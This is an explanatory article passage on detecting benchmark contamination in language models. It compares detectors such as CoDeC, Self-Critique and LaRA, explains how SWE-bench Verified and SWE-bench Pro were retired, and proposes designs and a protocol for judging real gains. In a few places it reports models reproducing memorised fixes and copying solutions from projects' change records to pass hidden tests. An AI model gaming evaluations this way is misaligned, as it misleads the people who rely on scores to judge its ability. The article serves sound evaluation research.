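Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data are public. It separated datasets used in training from newer ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. Plain likelihood scored 0.757, Min-K% 0.785 and the Zlib ratio 0.896. These figures are for whole datasets, and the two groups contained different kinds of data, since the seen datasets were parts of large pretraining collections while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news.

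A high score also doesn't prove that the model trained on the test itself. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, its score was high on other MMLU questions too. They accept that training on closely related data can raise the score, and think this helps distinguish specialised models from ones that generalise.

Low CoDeC scores are just as hard to interpret. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC to check Qwen3-4B, which scored 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K. Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predate both benchmarks, scored 14.9% and 1.3%, and the paper took the difference as a sign of leakage. But under the cut-offs that auditors have taken from the CoDeC paper, a score below 60% counts as no contamination. That is probably wrong for MATH, since the base version of Qwen3-4B could complete about a fifth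 of MATH-500 questions word for word.

Senatorov and colleagues also made a version of GSM8K that keeps the word problems but redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. All five models scored zero on it, including Falcon3-3B-Instruct, which had scored 78.1% on the original. Since the models can't have forgotten the word problems, they probably scored zero because every example now contained definitions in the same form, so one example always made the next easier to predict.

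### Why reinforcement learning leaves a fainter trace

GRPO trains a model on its own solutions, not on the text of the question or a reference solution, so a likelihood test on either has little to detect. Testing the likelihood of the model's own responses is not much better, because reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident on questions it was not trained on.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representation to Readout* that after RLVR on leaked questions, the model's behaviour on those questions changed, but likelihood tests became no better at identifying them.

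Self-Critique, the detector that Tao and colleagues designed for this stage, looks for a different sign. They expect a model that has often earned rewards on a question to settle into one way of solving it, and to have trouble leaving that path when asked. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most likely next token. The tester records the entropy at each token, which is near zero when the model is almost certain what comes next and higher when several tokens are plausible.
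2. The tester shows the model its answer, asks for a different solution and records the entropies again.
3. The tester compares the two lists of entropies, E₁ and E₂.

The score is

score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of shorter response ÷ length of longer response)

with zeros added to the shorter list so that the lengths match. If the cosine is 0.8 and the responses have 300 and 400 tokens, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A higher score suggests that the model practised the question.

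Tao and colleagues tested this by deliberately leaking questions. They mixed half of AIME 2024 and half of AIME 2025 into a large set of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They also used two artificial logic puzzles, Knights and Knaves (working out who is lying) and SAT (finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions). The table gives AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Recall is an older likelihood test that measures how much a passage's probability changes when unseen text is put in front of it.

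| Detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Self-Critique averaged about 0.7 here and 0.64 on another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. It was the only one of the four to clearly beat guessing on every test set. But each AIME result compares 15 leaked questions with 15 others, so by a standard approximation, the 95% margin of error on an AUC of 0.72 is about ±0.18.

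Contamination from pretraining can hide contamination from reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on half of the GSM8K test set. The model had probably already seen many of the questions in pretraining. The detection method Self-Critique worked much better when they kept only the questions that looked least familiar from pretraining, judging by perplexity.

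### Looking inside the model

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for traces in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. They write several questions similar to the suspect one, blank out key information in all of them, and measure the effect at every layer. They expect a practised question to differ from its neighbours in three ways:

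- Removing the key information shifts its representation further.
- The shift points more closely in the direction that is typical of the similar questions.
- The representation changes less when the blanked question is reworded.

LaRA compares each measure with its usual value for clean questions and averages the deviations over all layers. It requires full access to the model, while Self-Critique needs only the probabilities of a few top tokens.

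Gwak and colleagues tested three released models trained by reinforcement learning. For each, they compared 30 problems from the model's reinforcement-learning data with the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The last column gives the share of those training problems that LaRA identified with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Model | Perplexity, AUC | Self-Critique, AUC | LaRA, AUC | Practised problems found by LaRA (%) |
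|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 19 |
| LIMR | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 46 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4 |

LaRA did well on LIMR, but it did worse than both other methods on Eurus and was close to chance on Olmo. Averaging it with Self-Critique raised the AUC to 0.73 on Eurus but lowered it to 0.47 on LIMR, so an auditor wouldn't know in advance which detector to trust.

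Even the LIMR result may not reflect reinforcement learning alone. The practised problems were older than the AIME 2026 problems and came from different sources, so they could differ in style or have also appeared in the pretraining data. Perplexity should fail to detect exposure during reinforcement learning, so its AUC of 0.73 on the same problems is suspicious. When Gwak and colleagues trained LIMR further on a set that included its 30 practised problems, the AUC barely changed, ending at 0.81, but the share of practised problems detected at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 46% to 20%.

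Even at its best, LaRA could not reliably identify which individual questions had leaked. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 questions have leaked. A detector that catches 46% of the leaked questions and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones will flag 23 leaked questions and about 22 clean ones.

### How often detectors are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) audited three detectors on models from several families. In each case, a detector had to decide whether a model had trained on a particular part of a dataset, such as the training or test split of GSM8K. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Adding up the results by detector gives these totals.

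| Detector | Correct | Challenges | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 | 144 | 73 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 | 47 | 53 |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49 |

LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood scores, then tests statistically whether the suspect texts score as more likely to be training data than texts known to be unseen. The unseen texts must be of exactly the same kind as the suspect ones. A benchmark's test split may not meet this requirement, because it can differ from the training split in difficulty or style. The method wrongly reported that all three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark.

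Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids that problem by having a language model write the comparison texts. When this generator had only 2,000 samples to learn from, its texts were easy to tell from real ones, and the difference obscured any trace of training. The detector's score on one group of challenges rose from 12 to 23 out of 32 when the generator was trained on nearly the full data, but benchmarks are rarely large enough to allow that.

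CoDeC gave nearly the same score to the training and test splits of the same dataset. Telling the splits apart matters because developers may legitimately use a training split. The audit is a little harsh on CoDeC, though, since it counts scores between 60% and 80% as failures when they are officially inconclusive. CoDeC was also designed to react to related data, and it did rank broad groups of data in roughly the right order.

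The 60% figure also depends on the mix of challenges. In the OLMo 2 part, the models had trained on only one of the six splits, so always answering "no" would have been right 15 times out of 18. LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times and CoDeC nine. The audit did not include Self-Critique or LaRA, whose published results come only from the teams that designed them or from teams that designed competing methods.

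Detectors can also lose a leak's trace after further training, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

### What a positive or negative result justifies

If a search finds a test question in the training data and a person confirms the match, the leak is practically certain. It is still unclear how much the leak affected the model's score, because deliberately adding test questions to training data has raised scores by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

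A positive result from a probe justifies saying that the model has probably trained on this benchmark or something like it, but not accusing the developer of training on the test. The cause could be the official training split, a set of paraphrases or a difference in style between the suspect and comparison texts. It's reasonable to investigate further after such a result, especially if one model stands out from others on the same benchmark, which is how Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC.

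If a developer searches its data for a benchmark and finds no matches, the data it searched is unlikely to contain copies or close paraphrases. Others can check this if the developer publishes the data, as NVIDIA is doing.

A negative probe may mean only that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate what a probe could have found. Let m be the number of questions tested, and let e be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the leaked share of the benchmark must be at least about

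2.49 ÷ (e × √m)

An AUC of 0.70, roughly what Self-Critique achieved on Qwen, corresponds to an e of about 0.74 if the scores follow normal curves with equal spread. On MATH-500, a detector with this AUC would reach that 80% chance only if about 15% of the questions had leaked, and it would probably miss a leak of less than 10%. On a 30-question AIME, about 61% of the questions would have to have leaked for the same chance.

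Those are rough figures, and Shihab and colleagues found that the formula became unreliable at the small sample sizes it often recommends. The formula also assumes the auditor already knows how unseen questions of the same kind score. In their experiments with a small model, paraphrased questions left a weaker trace than exact copies, so a probe calibrated on copies would miss even more contamination. A clean result on a single AIME therefore rules out little except a leak of most of the exam.

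## Which tests can still show that a gain is real?

Contamination detectors miss many leaks, so it is safer to use a test that a leak could not have affected, or a comparison that shows how much a leak added to the score. These designs rule out different explanations for a gain.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contest held after training | Word-for-word leaks | Similar older problems, or a harder exam |
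| Newly generated problems, such as RandomCalculation | Memory of particular questions | Whether they test the skill that matters |
| Training on the test split as a comparison (the Oracle Performance Gap) | A large benefit from practising the test questions themselves | Earlier leaks, and habits specific to the benchmark |
| Private questions | Leaks through public web pages | Leaks through the holder or repeated submissions |
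| Rewritten twins of public questions | Recall of the original answer | Whether the twin is harder |
| Training on open data | Copies in the data that someone has searched | Distant paraphrases, and whether other models behave the same way |

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of programming ability from 2024 until early 2026. Each of its 500 tasks is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code without seeing the tests, and solves the task if the edited code passes all of them. OpenAI hired engineers to filter out faulty tasks when it created this version of SWE-bench, but stopped using it in February 2026.

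OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tests reject correct solutions. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

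The other reason is that models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

These faults push scores in opposite directions. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But a model that has memorized a project's history can use it to meet the hidden tests' requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter that the project had added in a later version. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. Some of those points may come from good guesses, and the figure leaves out any help from memory on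 sound tasks.

OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark. It did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The research group Epoch AI's page on its own tests of the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, well below what OpenAI's audit implies. The page also describes a February 2026 upgrade to the software through which models read and edit files, along with new token limits. Scores improved significantly without any change to the models. Testing the base model on the old set-up and the tuned model on the new one would have made that improvement look like a training gain.

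Passing the tests does not guarantee good work either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed changes that had passed and would have rejected many of them.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

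OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The 80.3% score looks suspicious. It corresponds to 587 solved tasks, but only 482 tasks are sound if the engineers were right, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, but the engineers named that as the main fault in only about 69. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with hidden requirements or misleading descriptions. The same calculation with the other review's counts gives 26. The model could have guessed what the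 tests checked for, remembered it or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

No single benchmark has taken over. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes one new kind of test, which Epoch AI released in June 2026. A model must rebuild an entire program without access to the original source code. Epoch AI has also started auditing other organisations' benchmarks, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

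### Private questions and who holds them

A private test avoids leaks through public web pages, but its value depends on who holds the questions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had built or checked the benchmark. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the training data contained similar tasks, or whether its tests have the same faults as SWE-bench's. Ganhotra argues that every published score, including those on private tests, should come with a record of the benchmark's audits, hidden requirements and leakage checks.

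An outside organisation that holds a test has less reason to favour one developer, but may be able to afford only a few questions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from other businesses, and has only ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%. The 640 scored attempts average eight per task for each of the eight configurations. But if a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the others, repeated attempts do little to reduce the standard error of its score, which is still about 15 points.

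If the model's weights are not public, an outside holder also has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The holder can keep the answers and hidden tests private, but must trust the developer not to save the questions.

Scores alone can also reveal information about a private test's answers. Suppose the test has 500 true-or-false questions, and a developer that knows none of the answers submits 101 random answer sheets. It flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answers each question the way most of the 101 sheets now do. The adjusted sheets are right only 51.8% of the time on average, but the combined answers score about 64%. This gain would not carry over to another test, where the developer would still do no better than guessing.

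A team that keeps only the training changes that raise its score on a private test is fitting its model to the test's questions. The test's owner can reduce this by limiting submissions or regularly replacing the questions.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that hiding the test data did not protect against saturation, the point at which the best models' scores bunch together near the top. Tests written by experts took longer to saturate. Hiding the data may still prevent leaks, because scores also reach the ceiling when models really improve.

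### Rewriting public questions

A rewritten twin is a new question that closely matches a public one but has a different answer. A model that has memorised the original answer gets no help from it on the twin, so its score should drop.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new word problems written by people. They matched the problems to GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

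*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Accuracy fell for every model when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant sentence that looked relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The extra sentence makes a question harder as well as less familiar, so we can't attribute that drop to memorization alone.

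Even changing a number can make a question harder. In the earlier question about how many divisors 360 has, replacing 360 with 720 gives a twin that needs almost the same work, and the answer is 30. Replacing it with 7,429 gives a smaller answer, 8, but the solver must first factor 7,429 into 17 × 19 × 23. Even a model that had never seen the original would probably do worse on this second twin.

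*MATH-Perturb* (2025) takes 279 of the hardest MATH problems and rewrites each one twice, once so that the original method still works and once so that it doesn't. When the method no longer worked, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16.5 points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 12.9. Scores fell much less when the method still worked. Memorised answers would be wrong in both versions, so they can't be the main cause of the larger drop. The models sometimes applied a familiar method where it no longer worked, but the problems that need a new method are also harder, which may explain part of the drop.

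In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), o1-preview scored 41.9% on Putnam contest problems and 19.6 points lower on versions with different variables and constants. Memorization is a more likely cause of this drop, since the same method usually solves both versions. However, the set has only 100 altered problems.

All three of those reasoning models are now old. The strongest recent models score so high on new mathematics contests that memorized answers could make their scores on older contests only slightly higher. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026, so even with perfect recall, its score on an older AIME could be at most 3 points higher.

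The choice of which questions to rewrite can also produce a drop in score. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 questions. It solves about 70 of them, and an evaluator rewrites only those 70. If the new versions are equally hard, the model will solve about 49 of them, so its score will appear to fall from 100% to 70% even though it memorised nothing. Evaluators should therefore choose which questions to rewrite before they see any results.

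### What the difference between two gains measures

Comparing gains instead of scores partly corrects for differences in difficulty between tests. In this invented example, a base model and its tuned version each take a public test and a new test built to match it.

| Invented scores | Public test (%) | Fresh twin (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Tuned model | 65 | 48 | 17 |
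| Gain (points) | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The difference of gains is

(65 − 45) − (48 − 40) = 20 − 8 = 12 points

This estimates how much more the training raised the public score than the twin score. The base model's 5-point advantage on the public test is subtracted out, whether it came from an easier test or an earlier leak. Someone who looked only at the tuned model would see a 17-point gap and might attribute all of it to the training.

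The 12 points measure the effect of leakage only if training without a leak would have raised both scores by the same amount. This may not hold even if the twin is only slightly harder, because training often helps most with questions a model already solves some of the time. Both tests must also use the same answer format, or the model may learn a layout that helps on only one of them.

The comparison also assumes that training on the leaked questions doesn't help the model on the twin. If the model learns a method from a leaked question and uses it on the twin, some of the 8-point gain also comes from the leak, and 12 points is too low an estimate of the leak's effect. This comparison can fail badly. In Spiesberger and colleagues' results on MuSR, practising half the questions raised scores on both halves about equally, so comparing the halves would show almost no effect from the practice.

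Even if all these conditions hold, the 12 points don't show when the leak happened. The tuning data may have contained the public questions, or tuning may have strengthened a partial memory of them from pretraining. If the base model's 5-point advantage also came from memory, leakage accounts for 17 points of the tuned model's public score.

A difference between the gains on two tests could also be due to chance. With 500 questions in each test, one answer per question and independent errors, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. With 100 questions in each, it is nearly 20 points, so a 12-point difference would be weak evidence that the gains really differ.

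### Training on data that anyone can search

Zarzecki and colleagues audited contamination detectors and concluded that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean. When a model's training data is open, as with Olmo 3, anyone can search every stage of training for the test questions, remove the matching questions from the benchmark and recalculate the gain on the rest.

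However, the remaining questions may differ from the removed ones. Famous problems are more likely to have been copied, and they may also be easier or suit a particular method. A better test would be to train two versions of the model, one with the matching texts and one without. That takes a lot of compute if the texts are in the pretraining data, so researchers have mostly added benchmark material deliberately to small models' training data or late in training.

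An open model can also serve as a control in the invented example. Suppose a search finds no public test questions in the open model's training data, and the same tuning raises its score by 14 points on the public test and 11 on the twin. The 3-point difference can't come from copied questions, so it probably reflects a difference in how training affects scores on the two tests. Subtracting it from the first model's 12-point difference leaves 9 points as the estimated effect of the leak.

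That estimate assumes that both models respond to difficulty in the same way, which is doubtful given how differently Qwen and OLMo models responded to random rewards. It is also less precise because it combines eight scores instead of four. With 500 questions per test, the margin of error grows to about 12 points, and reducing it to 6 requires about 2,000 questions per test.

### A short protocol

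Tu and colleagues propose that papers on RLVR should at least use equal budgets, report unanswered questions and check for contamination. The designs above support a similar procedure.

1. **Measure both models in the same way.** Use one answer extractor, one length limit and the same number of attempts, and give the base model the prompt that suits it best. Record how many questions each model leaves unanswered. Plotting accuracy against the number of attempts shows whether the gain survives when both models get more tries.

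2. **Train models from several families.** At least one should have open training data. Include a run with random rewards for comparison.

3. **Use enough questions and training runs.** Tu and colleagues ask for at least three random seeds. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, three runs of each method can reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more.

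4. **Include a test newer than every stage of training.** That means newer than the reinforcement-learning data and any model that wrote SFT solutions, as well as the pretraining data. The questions themselves must be new, because 38% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what matters* reuse earlier benchmarks or exams. Tu and colleagues also check that models can't complete the questions from their opening words.

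5. **Report results by distance from the training data.** Give separate scores for the held-out split, new problems of the same kind, other subjects and open-ended requests. A single average can hide a loss in law behind a large gain in mathematics.
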